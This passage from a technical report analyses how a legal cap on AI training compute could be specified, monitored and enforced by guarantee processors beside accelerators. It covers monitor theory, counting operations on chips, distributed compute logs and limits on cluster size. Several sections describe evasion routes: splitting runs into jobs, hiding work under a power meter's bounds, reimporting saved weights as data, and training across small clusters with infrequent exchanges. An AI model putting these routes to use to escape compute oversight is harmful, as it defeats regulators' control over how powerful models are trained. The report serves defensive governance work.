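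The influence total is too strict. For the invented 400-billion-parameter model, it adds the older model's 1.2 × 10^26 training operations to the 1.07 × 10^26 already counted, because that training influenced every word of the synthetic text. This brings the total to 2.27 × 10^26. Even a tiny model trained on a single page of that text would be over the limit, which the rule's drafters probably did not intend.

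The same definition leaves some discarded runs out of the total. A failed run's operations don't count if an employee uses its results to choose settings for the next run, but they do count if a program on the cluster makes the same choice. A regulator would have trouble defending that difference.

### What a monitor can enforce

A specification can also fail because no monitor could enforce it. Schneider worked out the limits for mechanisms that watch a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has only the record of one execution up to the present, with no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point in a single execution and nothing that follows could put it right. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, a term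 unrelated to AI safety that means some specified bad thing never happens.

A compute cap is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo the operation that took an unlicensed model over the limit. Schneider contrasts safety properties with a guarantee that paying customers will receive service. However long a customer has waited, the service might still come, so there is never a point at which a monitor should step in. For the same reason, a monitor could not enforce a rule that developers must eventually test every large model, but it could enforce a rule that the weights stay in the cluster until a test certificate arrives.

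Some safety properties are still unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating the events that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a property only if every violation occurs at an event it can block. In one of the paper's examples, nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. In another, the system must answer every request within three units of time. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because the violation occurs at a tick of the clock, which it can only observe.

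The EU duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold resembles the second example. A guarantee processor could block further training if two weeks passed without a receipt for the notice, but it could not make the developer send one.

The invariant for the job counter contains a similar mistake. If a licence expires when the count is at 1.2 × 10^26, the invariant becomes false even though the chip has done nothing. The engineer should instead require that a licence be valid whenever a batch starts above the limit.

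The distinction also matters for counting, because a processor that detects operations only after they happen cannot block the one that crosses the limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10^20 operations per second, so a one-second delay allows an overshoot of a millionth of the cap, and a one-hour delay allows 0.36%. Setting the limit in the code slightly below the cap would cover either overshoot. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extends the theory to finer levels of control, including monitors that suppress or insert actions instead of only stopping the system.

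Other rules concern several executions at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named this class and gave noninterference as an example. Noninterference requires that commands from users with access to secrets not change what other users observe. A record of one execution is not enough to check this, because it doesn't show what the other users would have observed without those commands.

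FlexHEG designs offer developers a similar guarantee, that a certificate will reveal only whether a workload complied. If certificates for larger models took slightly longer to arrive, they would leak information about model size, but someone would have to compare many certificates to notice. A guarantee that fewer than 1% of permitted runs will be stopped by mistake is also of this type, because no single run can satisfy or violate it.

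Engineers have to establish such promises by analysing the policy code before deployment. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the methods. They must also repeat the analysis after changes that could not affect a cap. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could have done, but it reveals the secret.

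Influence, in the ordinary sense, also involves comparing executions, because text influenced a model if the weights would have been different without it. The influence total avoids this comparison by counting every chain of data along which influence was possible. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow all similarly enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they cannot check. The drawback of the stricter rule here is that it counts the whole history of a page of synthetic text.

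A ban on military use fails for a simpler reason. The same model can translate the same engine manual for an airline or for an air force. If we call these situations w1 and w2, the readings are identical, obs(w1) = obs(w2), so the policy code makes the same decision in both, and that decision is wrong in one of them. A processor could serve only customers on an approved list, but the list's accuracy depends on checks that people make elsewhere.

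| Rule | Does a violation appear in one finite record? | Can the processor block it? | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Yes | Yes, if it controls each batch and all incoming data | Deciding what counts; getting complete counts from every chip |
| No training | Yes, once "training step" has a definition | Yes, if it recognises the step in time | The definition; a statistical classifier gives only a probability |
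| Cluster limit | Yes, once "connected" has a definition | Yes, if chips can connect only through it | Links that bypass the processor |
| No military use | No | No | Checking customers |
| Report within two weeks | Yes | No, because it cannot stop the clock | Rewording the rule as a condition for further training |
| Certificate reveals only compliance | No, it takes several executions | No | Proving it about the policy code in advance |

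### Checking programs before they run

A regulator might prefer to approve each program in advance instead of halting it later, but Rice's theorem limits what such a review can determine. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a program runs a long calculation Q and starts training a model only if Q finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program will train a model could also tell whether Q finishes, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every Q.

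An analyst can always find out whether a program with a given input exceeds the compute cap of 10^26 operations by running it for that many operations, but this is impractical because the check takes as much computing as the training.

The theorem allows procedures that work on many programs but not all. A regulator could refuse any program that the analysis cannot decide, or accept only programs written in a restricted form without open-ended loops. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much the theorem matters for AI workloads. Running an ordinary model for a fixed number of steps is simple enough to describe completely in advance. A mixture-of-experts model is harder to describe because the data determines which few of its many sub-networks process each token, so the developer cannot write out the exact sequence of operations beforehand.

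Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the processor log operations as they happen. The log is a finite list with every branch already decided, so counting the operations that led to a set of weights takes only arithmetic, and Rice's theorem does not apply. The developer loses some certainty, because a run that has been legal for weeks may still reach the limit and stop. The log is sufficient for enforcing a safety property, as long as the processor checks it before allowing the next step.

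### Finding the gap before deployment

Engineers cannot directly compare a specification with the intention behind it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) states that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. For a compute cap, the users are the people who wrote the rule. Engineers can ask them better questions and look for consequences of the specification that would surprise them.

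One way is to agree on concrete cases before anyone writes the code. The most useful cases are those where the candidate specifications disagree. The table applies the three versions of the cap to four developers without a licence.

| Case | Job counter | Chip counter (10^21 each) | Influence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.2 × 10^26 on 100,000 chips | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Four jobs of 4 × 10^25 that continue the same weights, on 200,000 chips | Allows | Allows | Stops |
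| Ten unrelated models of 2 × 10^25 each, one after another on 100,000 chips | Allows | Stops | Allows |
| A model of 10^24 trained on text from a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 | Allows | Allows | Stops |

The rule's drafters presumably want to stop the first two and allow the third, and only the influence total does both. They may never have considered the fourth.

Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this for ordinary programming by finding inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asking the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but asking people about examples seems at least as promising for officials, who are unlikely to read formal logic.

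The test cases have to check for two kinds of error. A specification that is too weak accepts something the rule forbids, and one that is too strong rejects something the rule permits. Researchers call these failures of soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri gives an example of a specification that is too weak, for a program that should list the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

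The test at the start of this section has the same weakness, because a processor that never starts a batch satisfies "start the batch only if". The specification must also require the processor to start every batch that the rule permits. Basin and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of enforcement.

A regulator should have experts read a draft specification and should also run it on cases from people who are trying to defeat it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested formal specifications that AI models wrote for 581 competitive programming problems. It turned each specification into a program and ran it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Human competitors had designed some of the inputs to break rivals' solutions, and these inputs exposed errors that the official tests missed. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that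 running the specifications revealed.

Engineers can also test the rule by trying to prove consequences that ought to follow from it. For example, dividing the same computation into different jobs should never change the verdict. An engineer who tries to prove this for the job counter will fail and may discover the four-job example along the way. The proof succeeds for the influence total because its definition does not involve jobs. Using more chips should also not raise the amount of training that the rule allows, and the chip counter fails that test.

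Amazon uses this approach for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may access what. Its engineers modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved general properties, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. They also compare the model with the production code on large numbers of random inputs. The proofs cover how Cedar interprets any set of rules, but a customer can still write rules that let the wrong people in.

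Two teams can also formalise the same text separately and compare the results. The best evidence for this comes from French benefits law. Catala is a programming language for lawyers and programmers to translate statutes into programs together, and its designers found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits. *Experience report* (2023) describes using Catala to replicate the government system that calculates housing benefits. In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, researchers without access to the official source code rebuilt the calculation, discussed it with the ministry officials who write the housing rules, and identified three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed.

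Benefits law is relatively easy to formalise because it already reads like a calculation, from facts about a household to a sum of money. Even so, programmers had made decisions that nobody noticed. The terms of a compute cap are less settled, and some developers will look for whichever reading suits them. Two teams formalising a cap would probably disagree about synthetic data within a day, which would reveal the question with little effort.

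Engineers can also use a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a simplified system, to find behaviour that a specification permits but nobody wants. If they replace 10^26 with 10 and allow jobs of up to 4 operations, the checker quickly finds three jobs that continue training the same weights, for a total of 12 operations. However, it can recognise this as a violation only if it has a second formal statement, in this case the influence total. The search shows where the two specifications differ, but people still have to decide which one is right.

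*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, testing specifications for 500 real software problems against programs known to be wrong. The original faulty code must fail verification, and so must most versions of the correct code with one small change. AI auditors then try to write a wrong program that satisfies the specification. Regulators could similarly keep a library of policy programs with known loopholes and require every new specification to rule them out.

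In the same study, a hostile search caught errors that ordinary tests missed. Of an AI model's fixes for these problems, 85.0% passed all the hidden tests, but only 58.2% also passed an audit that looked for inputs on which they behaved differently from the correct fix.

### Where verified systems have gone wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications.

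In one system, the server relied on a single network read returning a whole request, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. In another, the specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each command exactly once, so a duplicated packet could cause it to carry out the same command twice.

Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, but that count may understate the risk for a new rule about AI training. The systems studied implement well-known protocols, and computer scientists had agreed for years on what correct behaviour means for them, whereas a new rule has no such definition. The eleven connection bugs are also relevant, because a guarantee processor needs similar code to read counters and exchange totals with other chips. The team built a testing toolkit for these interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

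The same pattern appears in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), in which the blogger kirancodes tested a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. More than 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find a crash in the archive-reading code, which had no specification, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

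### When AI writes the proofs

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that few industrial engineers used formal verification until recently because writing proofs took so much labour, and expects AI to make it mainstream. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that the bottleneck in software has always been specification, verification and testing rather than implementation. If AI now takes over writing the proofs, specification should become a larger share of the remaining work.

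Proof writing has advanced quickly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives whole lemmas to a general-purpose coding agent with no special training in theorem proving, which writes the complete proofs. Lean's own slides (2026) quote Son Ho, an engineer on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

In the largest example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, on a detailed model of the processor. The work took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and it revealed 11 bugs. Software checked the proofs, so the two researchers did not have to read them, but they had to design the overall plan and much of the intermediate specification.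 Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The final theorem describes what a person at the keyboard would see. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, but running xv6 shows that it does respond. The proof does not cover information leaks between programs, and a guarantee processor that promises privacy to developers would need a proof that rules them out.

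Large proofs remain hard for AI. *Vero* (2026), a test on whole software repositories, reports 82 full solves in 344 runs. On *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a test of proofs about designs such as consensus protocols and memory caches, the best model proved 31 of 70 targets in November. Policy code that compares a total with a limit is far simpler than the systems in either test. But the protocol that 100,000 chips use to agree on the total is closer to the systems in TLAPS-Bench, so proving it correct could still take a lot of work.

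AI models are less reliable at writing specifications than at writing code. The best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51–58%, although current models can often write correct programs for the same problems. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written formal models of large systems often omit important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches.

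Ma and colleagues most clearly separated the skill of using a specification from the skill of writing one. Giving an AI model a correct specification raised the share of software problems it solved from 85% to 95%, but the model did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the share that were correct may be lower, because the auditors were also AI models and may have missed errors.

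Most of the failures came from incomplete specifications. The specifications were usually right about the functions they described, but 42.5% left out some behaviour that the task required. The job counter fails in the same way because its specification is correct for every job but does not cover the weights that pass from one job to the next.

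## Counting the training compute behind a model

The influence total covers every operation that could have contributed to a set of weights, so splitting a run into several jobs doesn't reduce it. To calculate the total, each guarantee processor needs a count of its own accelerator's operations. The processors then have to combine their counts without omitting any work or counting it twice.

### Counting one chip's operations

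The crudest way to estimate training compute is to multiply a chip's running time by its peak rate, but training rarely comes near that rate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA engineers, covers 608 training jobs on H100s, which averaged about 25% of the peak rate. For these jobs, the crude method would overestimate the total about fourfold.

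Performance counters do much better. Almost all of a model's arithmetic takes place in the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix multiplication. Pedersen and colleagues read one counter for the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active and another for the clock speed, and calculate:

operations per second ≈ peak rate × active share × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

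They tested this on thousands of matrix multiplications of known size. After they corrected for padding (zeros the software adds to make matrices fit the hardware), almost all estimates fell within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation.

However, this counter does not record the number format, so the same reading represents twice as many operations when an H100 uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The processor has to get the format from another source, such as the kernels sent to the chip. Other counters record instructions, which must be converted to operations. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small Nvidia devices, multiplies its count of tensor instructions by 2,048, the factor for one chip generation. Using a factor from the wrong generation would distort the total.

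Chips also execute more operations than the training formula predicts. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If a program recomputes everything, training takes about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. In one run on 256 chips, the training software left out the recomputation and reported 26% utilisation. The corrected figure was 33%, close to the 34% from the counters.

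The table applies these differences to the pre-training of the invented 400-billion-parameter model.

| Way of counting | Total |
|---|---|
| Training formula | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Formula plus full recomputation | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| The same plus 3% padding | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| Running time × peak rate, if the run reached 25% of the peak | 2.9 × 10^26 |

A cap therefore has to specify whether it limits the operations the chips execute or the operations the model needs. A guarantee processor observes the executed operations. If a regulator chose 10^26 from estimates made with the formula, a cap on executed operations would stop some runs the regulator meant to allow.

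The rule should also specify whether to count multiplications that a chip skips because of sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, and the company advertises twice the peak rate for such matrices.

Developers' own formulas can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips whose reported utilisation was 54%, while the counters measured 26%. The training software used sizes that were too large for parts of the model, which inflated its count about threefold. An undercount would let a run exceed the limit unnoticed.

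A processor could also analyze each kernel before running it to calculate how many operations it will perform. In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) collected 577 kernels from a wide range of programs and judged that 373 had operation counts that couldn't be read directly from the source code. In some, the data determined which branch the chip took. Others called closed-source libraries or contained a division that turned into several operations not shown in the source code.

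Operations are easier to count for matrix multiplication, since multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK of them. For one family of Nvidia kernels, Pedersen and colleagues used the kernel's name to predict the number of operations executed, including padding, to within 1,000. If the processor's owner were dishonest, the name would not be reliable, and the processor would have to check the code itself.

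### Estimating operations from power

A power meter can sit outside the chip, where the owner's software can't alter its readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the basic compute calculation, which multiplies the energy used by the number of operations per unit of energy. According to the paper, this efficiency depends in a complex way on the chip's power draw and other conditions.

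The method can work when no one tries to defeat it. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* calibrated it on a single small board and predicted the number of operations in other training runs with a mean error of 4.5%. All the runs used the same number format, and none was designed to mislead the estimator.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, considered an operator who tries to hide work. On an Nvidia A100, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold range due mostly to the number format. Even within one format, the energy per operation varied about twofold, mostly with the values the chip multiplied. An operator could declare some work, run it with as little energy as possible and use the saved energy for hidden work.

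Let h be the declared work as a share of what the machine could do in the same period. On the same scale, the hidden work cannot exceed either of two limits:

energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit: (1 − h) × g

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared format is g. The measured values were r_high = 2.19, r_low = 1.10 and r_hidden = 0.51 picojoules, with b ≈ 0.26 and g = 2. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity.

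That is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also built a schedule that declared 21.6% of capacity and hid another 41%, so the chip performed 2.9 times the declared number of operations without raising an alarm.

The bound falls to 5.9% under the researchers' strictest conditions, which include repeating the declared work on trusted hardware, knowing the chip's clock speed and assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two model configurations they measured. They know of no deployable way to establish the clock speed independently today. Power measurements are therefore more useful for checking another compute count than for replacing it.

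### Combining the counts

Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock already has an accurate count for its own accelerator, from any of these methods. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have reached its accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, describes such records as receipts that accompany intermediate results, so that a processor can trace the work back to the random numbers from which training began. The algorithm has four steps:

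1. The accelerator powers off for long enough to lose everything in its memory, then restarts. Any data left over would have no record of the work behind it.
2. The interlock creates a new session identity with a count of zero. If it reused the old identity, other chips would already hold a higher count for it and would ignore new work until the count caught up.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock sends its entire log first.
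4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

Petrie and Aarne use an example with two chips to explain why separate entries are needed. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log | Latest total from the log | With one running total per chip |
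|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

With a single running total, A adds the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000, so it counts its own work twice. If the two chips kept passing data back and forth without doing any more arithmetic, their totals would still pass 10^26 after about 110 transfers.

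Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity, 12 bytes for the count, and one bit to show whether the source is a chip or outside data. A million entries take about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB, though entries for outside data are larger. They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, and sending it would take about 0.2 milliseconds over an H100's connection to the wider network. But a log of that size sent ahead of a message of a few megabytes would make up most of the traffic.

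During a long transfer, the accelerator keeps working while the data follows the log, and this new work could affect the data sent later. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for the work to its own count in advance and halts the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends.

Sending 10 GB over the same connection takes about 0.08 seconds, enough time for about 8 × 10^13 operations at the H100's peak. If all 100,000 chips in a cluster added that allowance, the total would rise by less than a ten-millionth of the cap. The receivers keep the highest count instead of adding counts, so the error does not build up over many transfers.

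### Why the total should not be too low

The algorithm is meant to guarantee the following:

for every piece of data d on a chip and every session s, the log's count for s is at least the number of operations in A(d) that s performed.

A(d) is again the set of operations that could have contributed to d. The sum of the log's entries is at least as large as the influence total, so if the policy code keeps that sum at or below 10^26, the influence total is also at or below 10^26.

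The statement holds at the start because the chip's memory is empty. Each new operation increases the chip's own entry. When the chip sends data, it includes a log that covers the computation used to produce that data.

Only the merging step needs justification. A session performs its operations in order, so an entry of 2,000 covers its first 2,000 operations. An entry of 1,500 for the same session in another log covers the first 1,500, which are among those 2,000. The higher count therefore covers all of the session's operations behind either piece of data. Computer scientists use the same idea, called a vector clock, to determine which events in a network could have affected which others.

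Keeping the maximum also makes the counter tolerant of network faults. If the network delivers a message twice, the duplicate changes nothing, because the receiver's count is already at least as high.

The argument fails if interlocks combine entries incorrectly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could save space by summarising groups of chips. Suppose one message depends on 5 operations by chip A and 1 by chip B, and another on 1 by A and 5 by B. Both summaries are 6, so their maximum is 6, but together the messages depend on 10 operations, 5 by each chip. Summaries are safe if everything leaving the group passes through one node that keeps the full log.

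The guarantee also depends on the hardware. All data must pass through an interlock, the interlocks must be able to authenticate each other's logs, and the local counts must not be too low. If every chip undercounts by 5%, the log can be 5% too low.

Petrie and Aarne note a possible exception for work that never leads to a message. Suppose 100 chips each spend 10^20 operations searching for a good chain of reasoning, and only one finds something worth sending. The receiving chip's log rises by 10^20 operations, although the full search took 10^22. This resembles the problem of discarded runs, but it could happen many times within a single run.

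### When the total is too high

The counter can also stop work that the rule permits. The influence total applies to each piece of data separately, but the interlock keeps one log for everything on its accelerator, so two unrelated calculations there share a total.

Shared services spread the problem across a cluster. Suppose two teams each train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and send sample answers to the same scoring program. The chip running this program receives both teams' logs and attaches them to its replies. Each team's total then approaches 1.2 × 10^26, so the processors stop both runs, even if the scoring program never mixes the teams' data.

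Inference also inflates the total, because running a model raises the count on the chip that holds its weights without changing the weights. If 10,000 H100s served a model at 25% of their peak rate, they would together perform 10^26 operations in about 15 months. The count for any later training that used data from all of those chips would include those operations.

An operator could avoid some of this by regularly restarting the chips and reloading the weights from a saved copy. Petrie and Aarne's design attaches a signed certificate with the detailed log to exported data, so the saved copy could keep its original count. Separate scoring programs for each team would solve the other problem but require more hardware. Both remedies require developers to organise their clusters around the counter.

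### Data from outside

Training text, user requests and new code all enter the cluster from outside, and any of them could contain the results of earlier training. If a developer saved a model's weights elsewhere and later brought them back as ordinary data, the log would not include the operations that produced them. Petrie and Aarne propose two remedies.

The first is an audit of the data's origin. The interlock logs the amount of data and a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced the data. The interlock can then check that the auditor's hash matches its own.

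Random sampling is good at finding large amounts of data that don't belong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which proposes a similar record for a whole data centre, calculates that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records. The invented model's weights would take up about 800 GB at 16 bits each, and its 30 trillion tokens of training text would take up about 120 TB at four bytes per token. Hidden weights would therefore be roughly 0.7% of the data, and the same number of checks would almost certainly find them if the auditor could recognise them.

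Text written by another model is much harder to recognise, because an auditor can trace a sentence to a website without learning whether a person wrote it. User requests are also hard to check, because people can write anything in them. The *Fingerprinting* design places no limit on information hidden in them. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data in and keep a running total. At 1 GB a day, 800 GB of weights would take more than two years to bring in, but a compressed copy would take less time.

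The second remedy is a delay. The interlock accepts unaudited data only with evidence that its hash existed some time ago, such as an auditor's record or an entry in a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer who wants to reach 10^27 would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

The calculation is slightly off. Ten segments of 10^26 operations have only nine gaps between them, so the waits add up to 27 months. Thirty months would be right only if the data for the first segment also had to wait. The training itself adds nearly four months if 100,000 H100s run at full speed, and more in practice.

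Either way, the delay turns a limit on total training compute into a limit on training speed. The developer eventually gets a model trained with 10^27 operations, while every processor follows its specification. But the wait may remove much of the benefit. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about tenfold in 27 months, so a developer starting then could reach a similar capability with about 10^26 operations.

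Petrie and Aarne write that a delay of seconds might be enough to prevent separate clusters from training one model in parallel, because chips in a conventional run exchange data constantly. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips rarely exchange updates, would weaken this protection.

For honest developers, the burden depends on how much data can avoid the delay. Archived text would be ready in advance, and developers could bring back their own models with their certificates. But unaudited news and code would reach training three months late. A company that wanted to adapt a new open-weight model might also have to wait, while competitors outside the scheme started immediately. A cluster left idle during the wait would lose a quarter of its chip time for the year. Petrie and Aarne's rough threshold for a significant burden is a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, or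 5% if regulation requires the system.

Live services could not hold user requests for three months, so they would need an exemption. Even a three-second delay per exchange would add ten minutes to a task in which an AI agent consulted outside tools 200 times.

### What exists so far

Counting compute on a single chip is the most developed part of measuring training compute. Nvidia already uses its counter-based measure across large clusters, where it once revealed that a forgotten debugging setting had cut a job's efficiency by more than half. But the operators of those clusters want accurate readings, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that commercial GPUs still lack tamper-evident or trustworthy ways to monitor use.

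No public implementation of the distributed counter seems to have followed the 2025 report. Petrie and Aarne explain why their algorithm should work but do not prove that it does. The argument about maximums looks simple enough for a machine-checked proof. A proof of the whole protocol would also have to cover long transfers, chips that fail during a run, and certificates for saved data.

Petrie and Aarne list operation counting among the simpler checks for future work and estimate that a basic set of these checks would take about four person-years. That work would depend on other projects to build a trustworthy guarantee processor and an accurate record of what each accelerator does.

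## Limiting cluster size and detecting split training runs

A distributed counter needs a guarantee processor beside every accelerator. A limit on cluster size is simpler, because the regulator only has to control which chips can work together. If a developer can connect no more than 128 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 25 years at full speed, and nobody has to count the operations. The limit fails if the developer can divide the run among many small clusters and combine the results. The resulting slowdown depends mainly on the links between the clusters.

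### What counts as a cluster

The rescinded Executive Order 14110 contained an early legal definition of a reportable cluster. It covered any set of machines in a single data centre, connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Ansari points out that the order assumed cloud providers could reliably identify and report the relevant activity.

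A group of machines had to meet all three conditions to count as a cluster. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would not be one cluster, however closely they worked together. Whether each would count on its own depends on the number format. 60,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, which is under the limit, and about 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits, which is over it. The order referred to the theoretical maximum, so the higher figure probably applied.

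Companies can quickly design around a numerical limit, as Nvidia did with the link-speed limit in another US rule. The export controls of October 2022 restricted a chip if its processing performance passed a threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

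The A800 complied with the rule, but buyers could still build large training clusters from it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition and relied on processing performance instead, which brought the A800 under the controls.

| Definition of a cluster | What someone has to check | How chips outside the definition could still train together |
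|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A count of working chips | Several groups below the limit exchange updates |
| Shared location | Where the chips are | Two sites exchange updates |
| Link speed | The speed of every path between chips | Chips exchange updates less often over slower links |
| Total capacity | The number of chips and their rated speed in a stated number format | Several groups below the limit exchange updates |
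| Fixed set of chips able to decrypt one another's traffic | Which chips hold which keys | Someone carries saved weights from one set to another |

Even counting chips can be difficult if the owner is dishonest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men tried to deceive inspectors by replacing servers already smuggled to China with non-working replicas that had serial-number stickers.

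In the Fixed Set proposal, which Kulp and colleagues described in 2024, manufacturers would build chips in groups that can exchange data at high speed only within the group. Petrie and Aarne would get a similar result with encryption. The operator declares which chips need to send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then asks an outside authority for permission and for the receivers' public keys, or looks up the keys in a local table. It creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the approved receivers. Other chips might receive the data but could not read it.

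Because each sender uses the same key for all its receivers, an attacker who breaks into one processor can read what its partners send and forge messages from them. Occasional signatures with each sender's private key would make forgery harder.

The specification also has to define "connected" carefully. Suppose it limits each chip to two direct partners. One common way to average updates arranges the chips in a ring, in which each exchanges data only with its two neighbours, so this rule would allow a ring of 100,000 chips. The limit should cover indirect connections too. Let R(c) be chip c together with every chip that its data can reach, directly or through other chips. The invariant is:

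for every chip c, R(c) contains at most N chips.

R(c) also needs a time period. If the authority approved new groups every day, overlapping groups could spread updates across a whole data centre within days. But if R(c) accumulates over the years, ordinary repairs use up the limit. If an operator replaces one failed chip a month in a group of 128, the group will have had 140 members after a year.

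Encryption does not stop an operator from saving weights from several groups and averaging them elsewhere. A fixed set therefore also needs a limit on the data that enters and leaves it.

### How much outside bandwidth training needs

Developers usually divide a large run by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and different training text. The groups regularly exchange what they have learned, so that the copies stay the same. If a group exchanges one number for each parameter and keeps working during the transfer, its outside link needs a speed in each direction of

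parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step).

For a model with 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes per parameter and 10-second steps, each exchange involves 140 GB. Exchanging after every step takes 14 GB/s, or 112 gigabits per second, just above the link speed in Executive Order 14110. Exchanging every 500 steps takes 224 megabits per second, less than a fast 5G phone connection.

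| Model (10-second steps) | Steps between exchanges | Data per exchange | Outside link needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 1 | 140 GB | 14 GB/s |
| The same | 500 | 140 GB | 28 MB/s |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits each | 500 | 35 GB | 7 MB/s |
| 400 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 1 | 800 GB | 80 GB/s |
| The same | 500 | 800 GB | 160 MB/s |

If the chips have to wait for each transfer, they need faster links. At 28 MB/s, exchanging the 70-billion-parameter model takes 5,000 seconds, as long as the 500 training steps, so the chips would be idle half the time. A link ten times as fast would reduce the idle time to about 9%.

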